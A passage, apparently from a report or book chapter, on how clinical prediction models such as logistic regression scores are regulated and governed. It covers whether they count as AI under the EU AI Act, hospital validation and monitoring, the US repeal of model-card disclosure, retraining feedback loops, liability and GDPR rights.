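The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) were meant to help with such cases. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", because these models can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Under the same paragraph, many years of established use may be a sign of this.

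The paragraph can be read as exempting linear and logistic regression in general. Its reference to long use supports this reading, since few statistical methods have been used in medicine for longer. Interest groups, including an association of credit data companies, have disputed that logistic regression is AI under the Act, although some did so before the guidelines came out.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) disagrees. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 mentions regression only as an example of an optimisation method. On this reading, a regression used to make decisions about people, such as who qualifies for public benefits, would still meet the definition. ICCL also calls it "bizarre" to exclude a method because people have long used it.

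The council relies partly on paragraph 45, which contrasts improving a system's computational performance with adjusting its decision-making model. This argument is weaker than the rest, because a finished regression doesn't adjust anything until somebody refits it. The context of paragraph 42 supports the council's view better. Its heading is about improving mathematical optimisation. In the examples that follow, weather simulations and satellite bandwidth, machine learning speeds up or assists a calculation and doesn't predict anything about a person.

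The general exemption would also make the guidelines inconsistent, because paragraph 46 defines basic data processing as work done without "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of a system's life. Fitting a regression to patients' records is learning from data, so a fitted regression can't be basic data processing in that sense.

### The SPIDeRR test

SPIDeRR is a logistic regression, not yet in use, that estimates the chance of several rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire about symptoms. In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, María Villalobos-Quesada of Leiden University Medical Centre checks it against the seven elements that the Commission finds in the definition.

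| Element | Finding for SPIDeRR |
|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes |
| Has some autonomy | Yes while the computer was fitting the weights; no in use |
| May adapt after deployment | It does not, but the definition does not require this |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Yes during development; very little or not at all in use |
| Produces outputs such as predictions | Yes |
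| Its outputs can influence an environment | Yes |

The result was inconclusive. Tax calculators and spell checkers would also meet the four elements that SPIDeRR clearly meets, so those elements don't separate AI from other software. Classification therefore depends on autonomy and inference, which SPIDeRR showed mainly during development. In the Commission's view, an element need not be present throughout a system's life, although one could argue that SPIDeRR's features in use should matter more, because the Act regulates products on the market.

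Two other paragraphs of the guidelines make it more likely that SPIDeRR is an AI system. In paragraph 18, the European Commission says that software has some independence if it generates an output by itself, even if a person has to enter the data. In paragraph 29, it says that the requirement to infer how to generate outputs refers to the building phase. If we accept both, SPIDeRR meets the two disputed elements. So does the resuscitation regression, which takes its data from the record automatically.

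Paragraph 49 offers another possible exclusion, for systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission's examples are very crude, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. A regression that gives different chances to patients with and without sepsis does more than report an average. But as Villalobos-Quesada points out, the Commission sets no performance threshold, so a company could still argue that its regression is simple enough to be excluded.

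The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until it does, the company would be wise to assume that the resuscitation regression is an AI system. Villalobos-Quesada warns that this sort of caution may lead developers and hospitals to spend time and money complying with rules that were never meant for simple statistical models.

### High-risk duties and their dates

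The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent assessment. Rule 11 puts nearly all software that informs treatment in class IIa or above, where that assessment is required, so a clinical prediction model that counts as AI will usually be high-risk.

In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

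| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the device rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where product laws give equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses listed in the AI Act itself, such as credit scoring |
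| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices, a year later than first planned |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

From August 2028, the company selling the resuscitation regression would have to:

- manage its risks throughout its life
- check that the data are suitable and look for bias
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
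- give users clear instructions
- design the software so that people can oversee it
- show that it is accurate, robust and secure
- run a quality management system and pass a conformity assessment

Much of this overlaps with the Medical Device Regulation. The EU moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct scope but not medical devices, so both laws are likely to apply to these devices in parallel, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* explains. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would instead make the device rules the primary framework for such products, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

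The amendments may also help hospitals check for unfair results. Developers of high-risk systems were already allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they could not detect or correct bias without it. The European Union has now extended this permission to organizations that use the systems, under strict safeguards.

A transitional rule could give companies a reason to leave poorly calibrated models alone. If the company puts its regression on the market before 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties won't apply unless it later makes a significant change to the design. (If public hospitals count as public authorities, software intended for them must comply by 2030 anyway.) It's unclear from the amendments whether refitting the weights or correcting the intercept is a significant change, so recalibrating the model might trigger the duties. The Commission could remove this risk by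 stating that routine recalibration doesn't end the exemption.

### Device rules and reform in the UK

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from the EU's older directives. In its guidance, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) says that decision support software is usually a device if it applies automated reasoning, which can be as simple as a calculation. A regression can therefore qualify, and the MHRA intervened when a records system miscalculated patients' QRISK2 scores.

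Under the older classification rules, software that only calculates a risk has usually been in class I, so its manufacturer could declare compliance without an independent assessment. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's current device rules, so the resuscitation regression could need independent certification there but not in Great Britain.

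The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but reform of health AI regulation is under way. On 10 September 2026 an independent commission published its recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). They include stronger enforcement powers for the regulator and a proportionate way of telling patients when AI is used in their care, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* also reports a proposal to authorize products in stages, which it compares to the L-plates British learner drivers display.

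The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (Robinson, 2026, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*). Acceptance doesn't change the law by itself. If the new rules cover only software described as AI, British developers, like European ones, will have to work out whether a regression counts as AI.

### Regulating the technique or the decision

Changing one feature of the resuscitation model at a time shows what each law responds to.

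| Change to the model | American device law | EU device law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the regression with a neural network | Same criteria, but the basis is harder to explain | Same class | Clearly an AI system |
| Update it every hour from monitor readings, to guide urgent care | Becomes a device that the FDA regulates | Still a device needing independent assessment | No change |
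| Use it only to plan staffing, not patients' care | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Not high-risk as a medical device |

There is a reasonable case for rules that depend on technique. The EU justifies its extra duties by pointing to risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A regression with a handful of inputs can be biased, but it is easy to inspect and rarely behaves in ways its developers can't explain. In addition, many useful scores come from university researchers who give them away. If complying with the law costs too much, they may withdraw their scores, and doctors would go back to unaided predictions, which for survival after CPR have sometimes been no better than chance.

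But simple formulas, such as the kidney equation with its race multiplier, have caused much of the harm in this field. A wrong estimate can kill a patient whether it comes from a regression or a neural network. If regressions were exempt, a company could also avoid the AI Act's duties by replacing a neural network with a regression that doctors would use for the same decision.

The dispute over paragraph 42 matters less for medical devices than for credit or welfare decisions, because a regression outside the AI Act would still need certification under the Medical Device Regulation. But patients would lose the protection of the AI Act's specific duties, such as checking the data for bias, which is as useful for a regression as for a neural network.

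Rules that depend on consequences have problems too, because a product's legal status follows the use its manufacturer intends, while the danger depends on what the hospital does with it. For example, the company might sell the resuscitation score as an aid to discussion, and a hospital might then write a policy of withholding CPR when the score is below 3%.

American regulation doesn't depend entirely on how serious the consequences are either. A resuscitation score can influence whether someone lives or dies and still benefit from enforcement discretion, because the decision isn't urgent. Yet the FDA regulates software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need hospital admission. The exemption is also based on the assumption that doctors who can review a recommendation will notice when it is wrong, which Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gives reason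 to doubt.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the result of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach. The FDA paper covers only generative AI, but the two measures would suit a regression just as well. A resuscitation score used to inform a conversation has little independence, but a wrong score could have serious consequences. Software that automatically entered a DNR order below 3% would rank high on both measures.

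The seriousness of the decision and the software's independence seem a better basis than technique for deciding how closely to regulate a model. Technique can then help determine which tests the model needs. Any developer of a resuscitation model should have to show that the model's low predictions are calibrated and say which patients are missing from the data. The developer of a neural network might also have to show that small, irrelevant changes in a patient's record don't change the estimate much.

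## Who must check a model in use, and who answers for harm?

If the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for the resuscitation score, the hospital may be the first organization outside the company to check it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues did such a check on a model from the records company Epic that hundreds of American hospitals were using. They tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had it.

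Agyei includes this model among several documented cases of an "accountability vacuum". The term means that, even if laws apply, nobody has clearly been given the job of validating, monitoring or correcting the model, or nobody does it.

### What the hospital has to do itself

A hospital that uses a model no regulator has reviewed needs to do at least five things.

- **Keep an inventory.** The list should cover every model that affects care, including calculators and laboratory equations, with the version in use and the decision it informs. Without one, a hospital that learns of a programming fault like the one in QRISK2 can't tell whose care it affected.
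- **Name an owner.** One person should be responsible for each model and have the authority to suspend it. A committee can advise, but it may meet only once a month.
- **Test it locally.** The hospital should run the model silently on its own patients and check calibration as well as AUC, overall and for each main group of patients.
- **Set the threshold openly.** The hospital should record who chose it and how they weighed a missed case against an unnecessary treatment, so that clinicians and patients can question it.
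- **Be able to switch it off.** Staff need to know how to stop the model and what to do without it. Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, when the arrival of covid-19 patients set off many false alarms.

Small hospitals will struggle with the local test. Even if a model's predictions are well calibrated, the observed number of deaths will vary by chance. It will usually fall within about 20% of the predicted number when 100 deaths are expected, but only within about 40% when 25 are. A hospital with few deaths could therefore miss a serious calibration error unless it pooled its data with other hospitals.

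The hospital should also record what clinicians do with the output. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) recommends logging the alerts they override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. Government records from WISeR, Medicare's prior authorization pilot, illustrate why. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved 22 of every 38 that it had not, bringing the total to 84%. The same records show that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six contractors in the first three months, over problems including late decisions and apparently wrong denials. Medicare did not announce the demands, which became public after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

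The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance covers governance, local monitoring, bias and the reporting of safety incidents, but hospitals don't have to follow it.

### How many hospitals test their models

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. Of 2,425 hospitals, 65% used predictive models. Among those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they built their own models, belonged to a larger system or had high operating margins.

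The US health department's analysis of the 2024 survey gives higher figures.

| | 2023 survey, Nong and colleagues | 2024 survey, health department |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive models | 65% | 71% |
| Users that tested for accuracy | 61% | 82% |
| Users that tested for bias | 44% | 74% |
| Users that monitored models after launch | n/a | 79% |

Testing may have become more common, but the two analyses may also have counted differently, for instance in how they treated hospitals that test only some of their models. Both rely on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could answer "yes" whether it compared one model's alerts with a few charts or audited every model by race and sex. Even on the higher figures, about a quarter of the hospitals that use these models don't report testing any for bias, although American law requires reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination.

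### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

In the 2023 survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive models used at least some from their record software vendor. A hospital can't easily test such a model without knowing what data it was trained on and what it predicts. For nearly two years, federal rules have required vendors to disclose both.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department (HHS), certifies record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so nearly all of them have it. ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1. From January 2025, a vendor that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes or a "model card".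 They included:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, its intended patients and the uses it was not suitable for
- the data it learned from, and whether it used characteristics such as race
- how the developer had tested it, and how well it performed
- how the developer would monitor and update it

ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out the criterion in full. The information it called for included references to any studies of the tool's effect on outcomes such as deaths or length of stay, the evidence that matters most for treatment decisions. Vendors also had to manage the tool's risks under a separate requirement. The rule did not set a minimum standard of accuracy, so a vendor could disclose that a model performed badly and still comply.

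The definition covered any model that derives relationships from training data, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains. It therefore included logistic regression as well as neural networks, regardless of the dispute over whether regression is AI.

In October 2026 HHS issued a rule, HTI-5, that repeals both the disclosure and the risk management requirements from 28 December 2026. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says it aims to reduce the burden on developers, give developers and providers more flexibility, and support innovation. It argues that removing "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" helps providers care for patients, because developers will have more time for what providers need.

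ONC originally proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the final rule removed only 14 and revised seven. ONC dropped many of its planned cuts but kept the one to model cards, which accounts for only part of the rule's estimated $1.55 billion in savings.

ONC justified its proposal by saying that model cards had shown no clear clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic lists the reasons given for the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

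The first reason is probably true. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels, and a doctor on a night shift has little time to read one. But the main readers were the hospital staff who buy models and check their safety, as some of the public comments on the proposal pointed out. Most of the comments opposed the repeal. The argument about the FDA is even weaker, because the FDA no longer enforces device rules for many risk scores. The discrimination rule remains, but it doesn't require anyone to show that a model is accurate, and hospitals now find it harder to learn which models use race.

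Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reported in June that health organizations had been asking HHS for more help with governance and with evaluating AI tools. After the repeal, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract, and again at each update. A large hospital system can insist on this, but a small rural hospital often can't and is also less able to test the model itself.

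### Why a model that works can look worse

Models become less accurate as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) followed models that predict acute kidney injury for nine years. The models increasingly overestimated risk but ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed the error.

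Monitoring begins by comparing each month's predictions with what happened, but a useful model changes what happens. Suppose a model estimates the risk of a complication for 1,000 patients a year. It gives 200 of them a 30% risk and the other 800 a 5% risk, and both figures are right when the hospital introduces the model. The hospital then gives the high-risk patients extra care, which halves their risk to 15%. At a second hospital the extra care has no effect, but referrals have changed, and the patients given a 30% risk now have a 15% risk.

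| | Before the model | Hospital 1: the care works | Hospital 2: the patients changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications, high-risk patients | 60 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Complications, other patients | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Complications predicted | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Complications observed | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| High-risk patients' risk without extra care | 30% | 30% | 15% |

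At both hospitals, the AUC falls and the model overestimates complications by the same amount. But the model is preventing 30 complications a year at the first hospital and wasting staff time at the second. Only the last row of the table shows this difference, and routine monitoring doesn't measure it. Stable or rising accuracy isn't reassuring either, since a model can keep a good AUC while harming patients.

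### Three ways to find out

The cheapest approach is to track patients' treatments and outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. If a model works by changing care, high-risk patients should receive different care after the hospital introduces the model. Suppose the share getting the extra care rose by only ten percentage points. Because that care lowers risk by 15 points, the increase could explain at most 1.5 points of the drop from 30% to 15%, and most of the drop must have another cause. If the share rose sharply, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the extra care or some other change had helped.

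A more reliable approach is for the software to calculate every patient's risk but hide it from clinicians for a randomly chosen group. Clinicians then treat that group as they would without the model. About 30% of the high-risk patients in this group would have the complication at the first hospital above, and about 15% at the second.

The group whose scores are hidden has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. Hiding the scores of a tenth of the 200 high-risk patients would give a group of 20, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on their risk. Hiding the scores of half would give a margin of about 11 points on the difference between the two groups, which is small enough to detect a 15-point benefit in a year but not a 3-point one.

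Some clinicians will object to hiding a useful prediction. They have a strong case if a trial has already shown that the model saves lives, but nobody knows whether most models do. Giving everyone an untested model is also an experiment, and the hospital learns little from it. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) describes how New York University's hospital system completed ten randomized projects to improve its services within a year, which shows that such comparisons can be routine.

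The third approach is to pause the model from time to time, which suits models that affect how doctors treat a whole ward. After a single pause in summer, the hospital could not separate the model's effect from the season's, so it should pause the model repeatedly, in randomly chosen weeks. Doctors may still apply what they learned from the model during a pause, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. Pauses also test whether staff can manage without the model.

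| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking treatments and outcomes | Whether care changed when the model arrived | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Randomized group without the model | The model's effect on patients | Needs many patients; some go without a possible benefit |
| Random pauses | The model's effect on a whole ward | Doctors may carry on as the model taught them |

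Hospitals can't pause an allocation score, because somebody has to decide who is offered the next liver, but they could compare it with another ranking. Monitoring achieves little unless someone acts on the results, as the long-delayed adjustments to the British liver score show.

### How retraining can make things worse

A model that seems to have become inaccurate is usually refitted to recent data. At the first hospital above, refitting would undo the benefit. Suppose the hospital gives extra care to anyone with a predicted risk above 20% and refits the model every year.

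| Year | Predicted risk, high-risk group | Extra care? | Observed risk, high-risk group | Complications, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 15% | 70 |
| 2 | 15% | No | 30% | 100 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 15% | 70 |

Like the 1990s pneumonia model, the refitted model predicts a low risk for patients whose risk is low only because they get extra care. Every second year, the hospital withdraws that care and 30 more patients have the complication.

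An error can also become permanent. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a blood clot in the lungs. Doctors have rarely scanned patients in group B, so the records contain few of their clots, and the model gives them a risk of 4%, compared with 10% for group A. The hospital scans only patients above 5%, so group B goes unscanned and its clots stay out of the records.

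Scans find 90 clots in group A and 40 in group B, where doctors scan only patients with obvious symptoms. The recorded risk is therefore 9% in group A and 4% in group B, and a model refitted to these data will continue to leave group B unscanned. Its prediction for group B will look perfectly calibrated, although more than half of the group's clots are missing from the records. The hospital could expose the error by scanning a random sample of group B. Among 200 patients, it would find about 18 clots, while the model predicts eight.

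Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this kind of feedback in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. After one round of retraining on data that a model had influenced, the models' specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom they did not flag) fell by 9% to 39%. Using one model could also distort the data for another, since treatment that prevents kidney failure changes who dies. The size of the loss depended on assumptions about how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well their actions worked.

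A hospital can refit the model safely if it keeps a group of patients randomly assigned to care without the model, because their data don't have this problem. Otherwise, it needs to record each prediction and the treatment that followed, and use methods that estimate risk under a specified treatment. The most dangerous option is to refit the model automatically every month without anyone checking the result.

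### Who is liable

Agyei separates legal liability from professional accountability, hospital governance and regulation. A doctor might face a professional investigation, for example, without owing a patient compensation. In the United States, compensation depends mainly on tort law, which varies by state. McNair and Price (2019) explain in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence* that developers, clinicians and hospitals may all be liable if their conduct falls below the standard of care and injures someone.

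The standard of care for a clinician is roughly what a competent colleague would have done. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this standard to physicians who use AI.

| The model recommends | Is it right for this patient? | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Good result | Injury, and the doctor may be liable |
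| Standard care | No | Injury, but probably no liability | Good result |
| Unusual care | Yes | Good result | Injury, but probably no liability |
| Unusual care | No | Injury, and the doctor may be liable | Good result |

In both cells where liability is likely, the doctor departs from standard care. Doctors therefore face the least legal risk if they follow a model only when it agrees with usual practice, which removes much of the reason for having one. This could change if using a model becomes part of the standard of care, since a doctor who ignored a well-tested dosing formula might then have to explain why.

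A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for instance if it bought a model without testing it or kept using one it knew was faulty. In England, the NHS normally pays compensation for the negligence of its staff. The developer may be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning, but American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Vendors' contracts may also pass the cost of compensation to the hospital.

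Courts have decided very few cases about clinical prediction models. Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed more than 800 tort cases involving AI and other software for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* and found little on injuries from AI in medicine. Two other American cases are the nearest guide:

- In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a family alleged that a badly designed ordering screen had left a patient with less monitoring after surgery than the surgeon intended. A federal appeals court allowed the claim against the software company to continue. The case concerned an ordering system, not a prediction.
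- In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, families allege that an insurer used a model's estimate of how long patients would need nursing care to cut off payment. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract go ahead and dismissed most of the others. The ruling did not decide whether the model was at fault.

Doctors' organizations disagree about how much responsibility belongs to doctors. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, took the position that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding to it appropriately. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the responsibility divided. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA issue brief that gives distinct duties to physicians, developers and the organizations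 that deploy AI. In the brief, the AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its position isn't law. But the position fits the failures described so far. Only the company could easily have found the programming error in QRISK2. A hospital, but not an individual doctor, can discover that a model performs badly on its patients. The doctor is best placed to notice that a patient is frail when the score ignores frailty. If the law makes the doctor liable for all three kinds of failure, the company and the hospital have less reason to look for the faults that only they can find.

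The European Union has made claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court may presume a defect if the case is too technically complex for the patient to reasonably prove one. The directive applies whether or not the software is AI, so it would cover a company that sells the resuscitation regression even if courts decide that logistic regression isn't AI. It probably wouldn't cover a researcher who prints a formula in a journal, because it doesn't count information as a product.

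### Explanation and human review in Europe

European patients may be able to challenge a score before it harms them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but even then people usually keep the right to have a human review the decision, to give their own view and to contest the result.

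On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and made no decisions. If the court had accepted this argument, neither company would have had to answer for the refusal, since the bank could have said that a person made the decision and SCHUFA that it had only supplied a number.

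The ruling concerned credit, and the court does not appear to have applied it to a clinical score. If it did, the result would probably depend on how strictly the hospital bases treatment on the score.

| Use of a score | Would it probably count as an automated decision? |
|---|---|
| A surgeon mentions a 3% risk of death in a discussion about surgery | No |
| A doctor considers a resuscitation score along with the patient's illness and wishes | No, if the doctor really does weigh them |
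| Doctors almost always withhold CPR when the score is below 3% | Yes |
| A transplant centre refuses everyone whose eGFR is above a fixed figure | Quite possibly |
| A computer ranks patients for a donor organ, and those lower down get no offer | Quite possibly |

A decision still falls under Article 22 if the person who signs it has no real influence on it. European data protection authorities have advised that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant information.

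Health data get extra protection, so a solely automated decision that uses them requires either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the patient's rights. The usual legal basis for handling health data during treatment isn't enough. An unconscious patient can't consent, so a hospital with an automatic rule about resuscitation would need such a law unless it made sure that doctors really decided.

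People subject to these decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this means an intelligible explanation of how the system used the person's data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula doesn't satisfy the duty. It might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is simple to work out for a regression. For example, the 72-year-old with bowel cancer could learn how much higher the predicted risk of death would be if the operation were urgent. But, as with explanations for doctors, this would not show whether the prediction is right.

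The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions made with certain high-risk systems. The right covers uses listed in the Act, including emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. This exclusion covers most models that guide treatment. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general limits on automated decisions but kept stricter ones for significant decisions that use health data.

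These rights are strongest, and patients need them most, where a score works like a rule. In the much larger number of cases where a doctor considers a score before deciding, Article 22 gives the patient no right to a second review. The patient has to rely on the doctor to mention the score and on the hospital to have checked it.
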